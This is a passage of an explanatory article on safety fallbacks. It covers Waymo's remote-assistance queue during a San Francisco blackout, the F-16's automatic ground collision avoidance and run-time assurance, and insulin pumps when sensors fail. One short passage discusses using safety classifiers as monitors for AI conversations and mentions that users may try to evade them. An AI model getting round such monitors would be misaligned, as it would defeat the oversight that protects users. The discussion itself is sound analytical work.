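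Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The 1,593 stops include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in congested traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three-quarters of the crossings without a long wait.

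The cars could apply the four-way-stop rule, but in some cases they first requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe and appropriate to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, probably because the software must reliably distinguish a dead signal from one hidden from its cameras before it applies the rule. It must also determine whose turn it is when other drivers are improvising. An error could put the car in front of cross traffic, whereas a wait of a few seconds does little harm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote worker advises the car on the safest action but doesn't steer it, and that the car normally then proceeds.

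The fallback's trigger was uncertainty about a junction, its required behaviour was to stay stopped and request help from a person, and its exit condition was a response. The specification lacked an effective time limit. According to Waymo, a car waited until a person handled the request.

Some signals had been out since noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems with this arrangement until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Response times then lengthened, and cars stopped at junctions added to the congestion. The company suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

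Axios reported that outside experts first suspected the blackout had cut the cellular links to remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute or how fast its staff answered them, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that remote staff can clear 60 requests a minute and that 50 normally arrive. Almost every car gets a prompt answer, and the staffing looks comfortable. A blackout then doubles the arrivals to 100 a minute. If *a* is the number of arrivals per minute and *c* the number cleared, the backlog after *t* minutes is

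(*a* − *c*) × *t* = (100 − 60) × 30 = 1,200 requests after half an hour.

A new request waits 20 minutes while staff clear the 1,200 ahead of it at 60 per minute, even though each answer may take a worker only a few seconds.

The delay also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 40 a minute after that half hour, the staff reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute and need another hour to clear it. In practice a waiting car has only one request open, so the backlog could reach 1,200 only if the fleet had more than 1,200 cars in the area. With a smaller fleet, the queue would stop growing sooner because waiting cars send no new requests.

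This explains how a fallback can be safe for one car but unsafe for a fleet. It is prudent for a single robotaxi to wait 20 seconds at a dark junction. When several hundred do the same, each lengthens the others' wait, and the stationary cars become a hazard that no individual car's software was designed to account for.

A large fleet is normally easier to staff because the total number of unrelated requests from many cars is more predictable. A blackout removes this advantage because many cars need help at once for the same reason. Waymo had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), which reported on a March hearing held by the city's legislators. That is one operator for every 43 cars if all 70 work at the same time, which is unlikely. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the hearing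 that the company analyses demand for requests in detail and can increase assistance accordingly.

### The effect on emergency services

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency crews, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit (2026) reported that San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m., nine minutes before the suspension, to say that a car was blocking a fire engine.

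Emergency crews can normally phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car, but that evening the hotline failed too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the same surge disrupted both the fallback and its backup.

The harm depended partly on when Waymo paused the whole service, a fleet-level fallback. Sam Cooper, who runs Waymo's incident-response programme, said the company had not paused at once because its protocol was to get riders safely to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That is a fair reason to finish trips in progress, but Waymo could have refused new ones in the meantime. Its filing doesn't identify a threshold, such as a maximum wait for an answer, at which a pause would have started automatically.

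### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests and cross junctions more decisively. In the hypothetical queue, halving the 100 arrivals would prevent a backlog, while staffing for all 100 would require two-thirds more capacity within minutes.

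The mark is also a trigger, and it can be wrong. If Waymo marks a region too late, the queue may already have formed, and if it marks too large an area, the cars will have less human help at junctions where the lights still work. The change also removes some human checks when other drivers are least predictable. Waymo's evidence that this is acceptable is the 7,000 crossings, which it told the city were free of incidents. But remote staff may have confirmed some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how the cars perform without the check.

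Waymo also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training, improved its capacity to add staff during major incidents and created a triage system for urgent problems. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when its capacity would increase. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper said he could not commit to that at the hearing.

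Requests to remote staff need triage because cars should wait more after a collision like the Cruise crash and less during a blackout. Collisions are rare and mostly unrelated, so staff can usually look at each one immediately, but dark traffic signals can produce hundreds of requests at once. If both kinds of request join one queue, a car with a person underneath it could wait behind dozens of cars at quiet junctions. An earthquake could cause many collisions as well as a blackout, and then even a separate queue for urgent requests might be long.

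### Regulators' responses and demands for emergency tests

In January 2026 a CPUC judge questioned Waymo about the stoppages. The company first claimed that how many there were was confidential, then released the number. In May the commission's staff asked for more information on how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions. They found the answer responsive and on 14 August approved a larger service area in Northern and Southern California, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records. San Diego's public transport agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco blackout. The staff ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely on the road. In their decision, the staff made no finding on what caused the stoppages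 or whether Waymo was at fault.

The DMV's new rules require a dedicated emergency phone line and a two-way voice link in each vehicle by 1 July 2026, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state law behind them gives operators 30 seconds to connect an emergency worker to a person. This should help crews clear a single car, but a company that meets the limit on an ordinary day can still miss it when calls come in from across a city. The DMV took a harsher step in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways, but it did so because cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports.

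Waymo argued in its January filing that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its new rules. It said its cars had recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements. The company also claims that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. If that figure is right, taking the cars off the road for long periods would probably lead to more serious injuries.

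Koopman told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that Waymo's fleet can handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal). He also wants the company to hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. She said the blackout was not a freak event, because California often loses power.

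The critics have the better case on testing. Waymo's repairs address dark signals, but a flood or an earthquake could make many cars request help at once for some other reason, and it might also cut the phone network. A car that needs a remote answer to leave its fallback would then be stuck in it. Testing a few cars on a track would not reveal a failure that depends on the number of cars, so a drill would have to load the remote staff and the emergency phone line as heavily as a real disaster would.

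Koopman and Cummings also want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. The number of cars alone would be a crude threshold, because a small fleet with frequent requests for help can overwhelm its staff sooner than a large one with few.

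## Automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter takes control from the pilot when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It flies the aircraft clear and then returns control to the pilot, whereas Waymo's stranded cars needed a person to release them from their fallback.

Most of the accidents that automatic ground collision avoidance is meant to prevent involve working aircraft. A pilot passes out in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up in cloud, and flies into the ground. The Air Force calls this controlled flight into terrain. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, report that it caused a quarter of the Air Force's fighter losses over forty years and killed more of its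 fighter crews than any other type of accident. Extra training did not help, and experienced pilots were no safer.

Shapiro describes a typical rescue in *Point of Recovery*. A student fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from over 3 miles (4.8 km) to under 4,400 feet (1,340 m) within seconds. His instructor radioed "recover", with no effect. The jet then rolled upright and climbed by itself.

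### How the system takes over

Griffin and colleagues describe the sequence, which the software repeats continually during flight:

1. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery consists of a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, in which the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight.
2. It looks up the terrain ahead in a digital elevation map. The search area is normally a fan that starts at the aircraft and bends into a turn. The software divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side-on profile of the ground.
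3. It compares the two. If any part of the recovery path touches the profile, it requests a "fly-up".
4. The flight control computer checks that the supporting systems are healthy, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, cancelling the pilot's inputs where necessary.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the system hands control back.

The software checks whether the aircraft's recovery path would clear the terrain, rather than whether its current dive would. The system can therefore wait until the last safe moment to trigger a fly-up, even when the aircraft is diving straight at a mountain.

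Reducing the terrain to its highest points makes the comparison quick, but it treats a peak at the edge of the fan as if it stood directly ahead. A wider fan would therefore detect more threats but cause more needless fly-ups.

If the pilot is still unconscious when the exit condition is met, the system gives back control with nobody flying the aircraft. The software can start another recovery if the aircraft heads for the ground again, but it can't land. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) is a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on fitting the system to light aircraft. It considers leaving the autopilot on after the recovery until the pilot disengages it.

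### Calculating the last safe moment

A simple model gives the height at which the recovery has to start. The pull-up bends the flight path into an arc. One g of the lift supports the aircraft's weight and the rest turns it upwards, so at speed *v* and a pull of *n* g the radius of the arc is *v*²/(*g*(*n* − 1)). An aircraft that levels out from a dive at angle *γ* loses

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*)/(*g*(*n* − 1)).

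An aircraft in a 30° dive at 200 m/s loses 40,000 × 0.134/(9.81 × 4) ≈ 137 m of altitude during a 5 g pull-up. Before the pull-up begins, it descends at *v* sin *γ*, so it loses another 100 m for each second of delay. The table gives the same quantities for other dives at 200 m/s.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 35 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 100 m |
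| 60° | 510 m | 173 m |

The model assumes constant speed, flat ground, wings that are already level and a full 5 g from the first instant. It leaves no margin for map or position errors. It subtracts the aircraft's full weight from the lift, although in a dive only part of it opposes the pull-up. Correcting this reduces the 137 m to about 134 m. The other simplifications matter more. For example, an inverted aircraft has to roll upright before it can pull away from the ground, and it keeps falling while it rolls.

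The pilot's reaction time explains why an automatic takeover can cause fewer false triggers than a warning. If a pilot needs three seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pull up, the warning in the 30° dive has to sound at 437 m. A pilot who intends to start pulling out at 300 m therefore hears it on every pass. An automatic recovery that starts within half a second can wait until 187 m. Griffin and colleagues found that earlier F-16 warning systems sounded so often that pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

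### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers worked from three requirements, in order of priority:

- Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
- Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their missions, which include flying low and in close formation.
- Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one takes precedence. If a recovery might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system goes inactive, even though it may then fail to respond to a real emergency.

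Preventing collisions ranks low among the system's priorities because pilots switch off equipment that keeps interrupting them, as FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains. Suppose one design would prevent every ground collision but triggers so often that a third of pilots disable it, while another misses 2 per cent of collisions and everyone leaves it on. The first prevents 67 per cent of collisions across the fleet and the second 98 per cent. A needless fly-up can also be dangerous, for instance if it pulls the aircraft into another flying just above.

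LeClair and colleagues separate two kinds of false trigger. They call an unnecessary intervention a "nuisance" only if it is safe for the pilot not to respond. If it could lead to an accident unless the pilot acts, they classify it as an unsafe operating condition, which must be much less likely. Their proposed civil version also lets the pilot disconnect the system and take over at once.

When a sensor may be unreliable, the system leaves the pilot in control. This is sensible because the pilot is usually awake and competent, but it may be fatal in the rare case that the pilot has fainted.

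A robotaxi has no driver to rely on after a collision, but it could still follow the first requirement. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a NASA flight-test plan, states this requirement as manoeuvring only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". A similar rule might have kept Cruise's car from pulling over if its software had detected how uncertain its estimate of the pedestrian's position was.

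### Flight tests against real mountains

The NASA team tested the trigger by flying an F-16 toward the ground. Skoog's plan called for pilots to aim at a peak near Edwards Air Force Base in California, at speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum. The dives were as steep as vertical and started either upright or inverted. The team simulated every run first. It wanted to measure errors in the navigation, the map and the autopilot separately, and to check that pilots could physically tolerate the recovery.

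Skoog measured the margin as "available reaction time", how much longer the recovery could have waited and still cleared the ground, which makes shallow and steep dives comparable. The first runs had at least four seconds. In selected runs, which recreated accidents, the testers then reduced the margin to three seconds, then two, then a minimum of 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. In the 30° dive above, 1.5 seconds is a margin of 150 m.

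If the control room called an abort before the fly-up began, the pilot could start a recovery with the gun trigger and then fly out manually. The plan included separate blocks of flights to check for false activations, in which crews flew manoeuvres that should not set the system off.

According to Shapiro, the testing ended in autumn 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. This result applies to the conditions the crews flew, which the team had based on past accidents. Skoog put the system's effectiveness at 98 per cent, according to the National Guard. Griffin and colleagues claimed the tests had shown that the system would have prevented all past F-16 ground collisions that happened with the landing gear up.

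Engineers had flown an early version in the mid-1980s and demonstrated a later one on a standard F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive at the time. According to Skoog's plan, the system could have prevented seven accidents and five deaths that had occurred since the later project began.

### Saves and known limits

The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and more than 600 had it by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and says it moved to the F-35 in 2019. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives a later count from the manufacturer of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install the system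 on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

These counts are fairly reliable because the Air Force Safety Center reviews the flight data before it confirms a save, a review that can take three months, according to Asia Times. The counts don't measure how often the system intervenes needlessly, but pilots' reactions are indirect evidence of that. Skoog recalled in Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* that many pilots had resisted the system, then completely changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

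The system goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear, because a normal landing is a deliberate descent to the ground. Several operators also wanted protection during landing. A study found that automatic recoveries during this phase would be hard to integrate and could trigger needlessly, so Griffin and colleagues recommended automating parts of the landing instead.

The other weakness of Auto GCAS is that it shares equipment with the pilot, so one fault can both disorient the pilot and disable the fallback meant to protect a disoriented pilot. In May 2023 an F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after take-off. Within about another 30 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024), it had lost its main navigation unit, the horizon lines on the pilot's display and Auto GCAS. The pilot, who was in cloud with two horizon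 displays that disagreed, became disoriented and ejected at 710 feet (216 m), and the aircraft crashed.

The FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 has flown into terrain while under control since the Air Force installed the system. The 2023 crash doesn't clearly contradict this, because the pilot couldn't determine the aircraft's attitude and so couldn't control it. But a count limited to working aircraft leaves out cases in which the same fault impairs the aircraft and disables the backup.

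### The general form

Control engineers call this kind of design the Simplex architecture, or more broadly run-time assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. The first version of Auto GCAS likewise protected an F-16 during tests of an automated attack system.

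Let *S* be the set of safe states, such as flight above the ground and within the aircraft's limits. Let *R* be the part of *S* from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state under the main controller. The main controller stays in control if that state lies in *R*; otherwise, the monitor immediately switches to the backup.

A system that starts in *R* stays safe however badly the main controller behaves, because each step either keeps the system in *R* or hands control to the backup while the system is still in *R*, where the backup is known to work. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so that controller may be a pilot, a neural network or a random-number generator. It requires an accurate prediction and a switch that takes effect before the system leaves *R*. In practice, designers shrink *R* by a margin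 to cover errors and delay.

In the simple dive, an aircraft at 200 m/s and 30° is inside *R* only above 137 m. Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates the backup maneuver and checks whether the resulting path clears the terrain, rather than storing a list of such states. It also departs from the pure form by staying inactive when its data may be unreliable, whereas a monitor for an unproven controller should usually switch to the backup in that case.

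The monitor needs a separate rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows switching back once the system is safe and stable. If the monitor returned control when the state was barely inside *R*, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, as in the example of the overheating lift with a single temperature limit.

A weaker backup makes *R* smaller and forces earlier intervention. With a 2 g pull-up, the aircraft in the example would lose 546 m, four times as much. This matters for civil aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. Light aircraft have the advantage that they fly slowly (at 60 m/s the same pull-up loses only 49 m) and can turn tightly. Systems for them therefore compare at least three escapes: a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right. If any of these escapes clears the terrain, the pilot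 can safely continue.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards body ASTM International turned the pattern into a written practice for aircraft, F3269, whose current version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before use that software meets its safety requirements. Developers can then use complex or off-the-shelf functions that have not gone through the traditional aerospace process.

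The standard specifies the components of the assurance system and, according to ASTM's statement of scope, includes requirements and recommended practices for setting the safe boundaries and determining which hazards the system covers. The protective components must meet their own design-assurance requirements, so most of the evidence for safety has to come from the monitor and the backup rather than the complex function. The monitor and backup are usually much easier to examine; for example, a roll followed by a pull-up has a handful of parameters, while a neural network may have millions.

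The 2017 version covered only unmanned aircraft. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applied it to learned components, on the grounds that unexpected behavior in such a component is acceptable if the surrounding architecture stops it from affecting safety.

NASA developed automatic collision avoidance software with F3269 in mind, and LeClair and colleagues tested it on a light aircraft with a commercial autopilot. Over 53 flights, it avoided terrain in recreations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. A protective system that follows a recognised architecture can still contain serious errors, and these can cause a crash because the system has the authority to take control.

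### Learned controllers

*DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Air Force and the US defence research agency DARPA were flying F-16s modified for AI control, with people supervising. When software flies the aircraft, there is less reason to rank "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", because an AI pilot won't get annoyed and switch the system off. Unneeded fly-ups still waste flights, but the monitor can intervene earlier than it would with a human pilot.

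*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make the backup less restrictive for mobile robots that follow a path. The system has several candidate backups and calculates during operation which states each can recover from in the current context. One backup may be able to recover from states that another can't, so having several enlarges the set of recoverable states and lets the main controller keep control for longer. The system remained safe when the team injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples. Ground robots are an easier case than fighter aircraft because they can usually stop.

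*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes wider use of the pattern because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. In its scheme, testing supplies the thresholds for a Simplex loop, and formal verification supplies the monitors and constraints. The protection therefore depends on how well the tests reveal important failures.

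Even a correct monitor enforces only the conditions its designers included in the safe set. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing filters for self-driving vehicles mainly check for collisions and for leaving the drivable area. A vehicle can pass these checks and still take a route that prevents it from completing its journey within the remaining budget or without entering a restricted area. The framework also checks each high-level command against the budget and restricted areas.

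### When the safe set or the backup is missing

The guarantee depends on a measurable safe set and a trusted backup. Instruments can measure an aircraft's height, speed and distance to terrain, and designers can use the laws of motion to predict its path. No instrument measures how close a conversation with an AI system is to harming someone. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags dangerous text, can estimate the risk, but its score is not a distance from a known boundary. The designer therefore can't calculate the last safe moment to switch to the fallback and has to choose a threshold from examples.

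Without a backup, the monitor can only raise an alarm. If nobody has established what the backup can handle, switching to it may replace one hazard with another. A weaker language model may do less damage as a backup because it can do less, but nobody has proved that its answers are safe, whereas engineers can prove that a pull-up is safe within known limits.

Such systems can still reduce harm, but showing that they do requires measuring the error rates of the trigger and the backup. Those rates apply only to conditions similar to the ones tested. Users may also try to evade a classifier, a problem that Auto GCAS doesn't have.

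## Automated insulin delivery when the glucose sensor fails

The F-16's collision avoidance system leaves control to the pilot when its data may be wrong. An automated insulin system that loses its glucose sensor also relies on a person to take over, but that person may be asleep, four years old or under anaesthetic. Until someone responds, the pump has to deliver insulin without glucose readings to guide the dose.

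People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose from the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures, unconsciousness or death. Too little causes hyperglycaemia (high glucose). A severe lack leads to ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal condition in which the body breaks down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood.

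### How the loop works

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes, and sends the reading by radio. An algorithm compares each reading with a target and raises or lowers the insulin dose accordingly. A pump delivers the insulin through a short tube under the skin, and later readings show the effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the algorithm as a medical device in its own right.

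Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each dose feeds back into the next. In an open loop, the pump follows a preset programme whatever the glucose level. In a clearance letter, the FDA (2025) describes the Omnipod 5, made by the US company Insulet, as a hybrid that can run either way.

The preset programme supplies basal insulin, the steady background dose that the body needs even without food. Basal insulin makes up about 30 to 50 per cent of a user's daily insulin, according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*. Users need additional, larger doses for meals.

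Insulin from a pump takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, keeps working for several hours, and cannot be removed once it is under the skin. An overdose may therefore show up only after the pump has stopped.

### Why neither continuing nor stopping is safe

Suppose an adult needs *b* units of insulin an hour to hold glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by *S*. If the pump delivers *r* units an hour for *t* hours, glucose eventually changes by

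*S* × (*b* − *r*) × *t*.

The table uses *b* = 0.8 units an hour and *S* = 2.8 mmol/L, which are plausible values for an adult. When the sensor fails, the algorithm is delivering 3 units an hour to bring down a high reading.

| What the pump does | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at 3 units an hour | −2.1 mmol/L | −3.1 mmol/L | −49 mmol/L |
| Stops | +0.7 mmol/L | +1.1 mmol/L | +18 mmol/L |
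| Delivers the correct preset rate, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers a preset rate 25 per cent too high, 1.0 | −0.2 mmol/L | −0.3 mmol/L | −4.5 mmol/L |

A pump stuck at its last dose overnight would deliver a dangerous overdose. The fall of 49 mmol/L indicates the size of that overdose but couldn't actually happen, because no user's glucose starts that high. Even a user who started at 15 mmol/L would receive enough surplus insulin within 1.8 hours to bring them to 3.9 mmol/L, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia.

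Stopping insulin delivery is the right response when glucose is already low, but it can lead to ketoacidosis within hours because pumps contain only fast-acting insulin, which leaves the user with no long-lasting supply in the body. Stopping looks harmless for the first half-hour, and the table understates the danger because it shows only glucose, not acid. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first algorithm of this kind that could work with different makers' pumps and sensors, it warned that a loss of communication between devices could lead to low glucose or to high glucose, including ketoacidosis.

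An insulin pump therefore has to be fail-operational in Kopetz's sense, with a minimal service in place of a stop.

### The preset rate as a fallback

*Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner* claims that all existing closed-loop systems return to the user's preset basal rate when the system fails. The Omnipod 5 is slightly more cautious. According to an FDA document reproduced by Innolitics, a medical-device software firm, it enters a state called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without sensor data and while a new sensor warms up. In this state, it delivers "no more than" the preset basal rate. It returns to full automation when it receives a valid glucose value.

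The cap guards against an insulin overdose caused by the algorithm. It brings some risk of high glucose, which is reasonable for a short gap in sensor readings because low glucose can disable a person faster. It does not protect against a preset rate that is too high.

The trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* set a similar limit. It required preprogrammed delivery to start within 30 minutes of losing sensor readings, to prevent both too little and too much insulin. In the example above, the extra ten minutes at the old dose would lower glucose by another 1 mmol/L. A shorter limit would reduce the excess insulin, but it would also start the fallback whenever the user's body briefly blocked the radio signal.

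The trial had a separate fallback for failures that left the sensor working. The pump could then use its own low-glucose feature, which suspends insulin without the closed-loop algorithm. This is better than going straight to the preset rate because the pump can still act on good glucose readings when the algorithm fails.

Unlike most triggers, sensor warm-up is predictable. A user who replaces the sensor in the morning will be awake, with a finger-prick meter to hand, during the gap in readings. Replacing it at bedtime means sleeping while the algorithm is in its limited state.

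The Omnipod 5 also has a mode for a change in the user's body rather than a fault. Exercise makes the body respond more strongly to insulin, so the user can select "Activity" beforehand. The algorithm then delivers less insulin and targets a glucose level of 150 mg/dL (8.3 mmol/L). The user has to turn this mode on, so it doesn't protect someone who forgets to do so before a run.

### When the preset rate is wrong

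A fixed rate is safe only if it roughly matches the user's insulin needs, which change over time. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner* cites evidence that unexpected deviations in insulin requirements occur as often as expected ones. It also warns that a system falling back on a badly set rate may expose the user to persistently low or high glucose.

Automation can hide an error in the preset rate. If the rate is 25 per cent too high, the algorithm may reduce every dose and keep the user's glucose in range for months, so nobody has a reason to correct the setting until the sensor fails and the pump starts using it. Growing children are particularly at risk, since a rate that suited them at the last clinic visit may no longer fit.

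The FDA says that closed-loop devices in general can hide a patient's decline, because stabilising the patient's readings can prevent an alarm that would have alerted staff.

A partial remedy is to regularly compare the preset rate with the rate the algorithm has delivered between meals. If the difference is large and lasting, the user or doctor should review the setting before the system has to fall back on it.

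### What the international standard requires

The main technical standard is IEC 60601-1-10, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and automatically adjust a treatment to control it, including devices that use neural networks. The FDA uses the standard's definition of a fallback mode, which is the mode or state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". The standard covers these modes in clause 8.2.2.3.

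The definition leaves out undetected faults and, like most engineering definitions, changes in the user. It does not count a user falling asleep as a fault, even though the person meant to answer the pump's alarm is then unavailable.

A final draft of the standard's second amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), requires manufacturers to describe the controller's modes of operation and provide a log of its targets, outputs and measurements. The length and detail of the log depend on the hazards. If practicable, manufacturers must also build and justify a mathematical model of how patients respond, including how they differ. Such a model lets testers remove the sensor from thousands of simulated people at different points during a meal or a night. If the device needs a fallback, the standard also requires an alarm, according to the Johner Institute, a medical-device regulation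 consultancy.

Under the amendment, the standard does not cover a machine that only stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls below a threshold, but it does cover one that also automatically restarts the infusion based on the patient's readings. This distinction is useful because stopping a drug once requires much less knowledge of the patient than deciding when to give it again.

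The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), the original edition, describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use. The word "shall" in it marks what a manufacturer must do to comply with the standard, but does not create a legal duty to comply.

European law is binding but less specific. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers of devices with software to take appropriate measures to eliminate or reduce the risks from a single fault. The Johner Institute notes that the regulation puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class but has no safety requirements specific to them. When the institute wrote its summary, the EU had not yet harmonised IEC 60601-1-10 under the regulation, so a device that met the standard was not legally presumed to comply with the regulation.

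### FDA guidance and binding controls

In the United States, FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's clause on fallback modes and describe every such mode in their application to sell the device. This guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way.

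The guidance gives an example that closely fits an insulin pump. If a sensor disconnects and the device can't resolve the problem, it can switch to open-loop mode and continue treatment at a predetermined level while it notifies the user. The device should tell the user why the mode changed, how much of the drug it has delivered and how to fix the problem. The fallback should not obstruct a user who wants to take over.

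The binding requirements are in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which added section 862.1356 to the federal device rules. The FDA wrote the section after reviewing Control-IQ, an algorithm from Tandem Diabetes Care, in 2019. It places such algorithms in the middle of three risk classes if they meet a list of "special controls". An algorithm that doesn't meet them falls into the highest class and needs full premarket approval.

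Under these controls, the manufacturer must show that "safe therapy is maintained" when communication with a connected device is interrupted, lost or re-established. This requires treatment to continue and covers both the start and the end of the fallback. Tests must also show that the system correctly handles and logs critical events, such as a blocked tube, during the interruption. The controls don't specify a dose or a time limit, so a 20-minute limit and a 30-minute limit could both pass if the FDA decides the manufacturer's measures are appropriate.

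The controls are much more exact about records. The algorithm must store its commands and the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, the loss and return of connections, and alarms with users' acknowledgements of them. Investigators can use the acknowledgements to measure how long users take to respond, which the European log for driverless vehicles doesn't cover for passengers. The guidance would add every change of mode to the record. This matters because the fallback starts only after the connection has been lost for a set time, such as 20 minutes.

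The same controls apply to simpler algorithms. In February 2026, the FDA cleared one from Medtronic MiniMed that responds to predicted low glucose. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) describes software that has no user interface and sends its alerts through the pump or a phone app. A company that tests only the algorithm would therefore miss cases where an alert doesn't reach the user, such as when the phone's battery is dead.

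### Missing readings and false readings

A lost signal is an easy trigger for the fallback mode because the system only has to count the minutes since the last reading. Wrong readings are harder to detect. *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, a review of simulated medical data, notes that clinical staff may recognise a sensor error and ignore it, whereas a closed-loop controller accepts the reading and may change the treatment.

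To guard against sensor error, the closed-loop trial asked participants to check the sensor against a finger-prick test before breakfast and before the evening meal. If the sensor read more than 3.0 mmol/L too high, they recalibrated it. The investigators had derived this rule from simulations of low and high glucose. An overestimate is the more urgent error because it makes the algorithm give too much insulin. If the algorithm has a target of 6 mmol/L and the sensor reads 3 mmol/L too high, the user's true glucose settles near 3 mmol/L.

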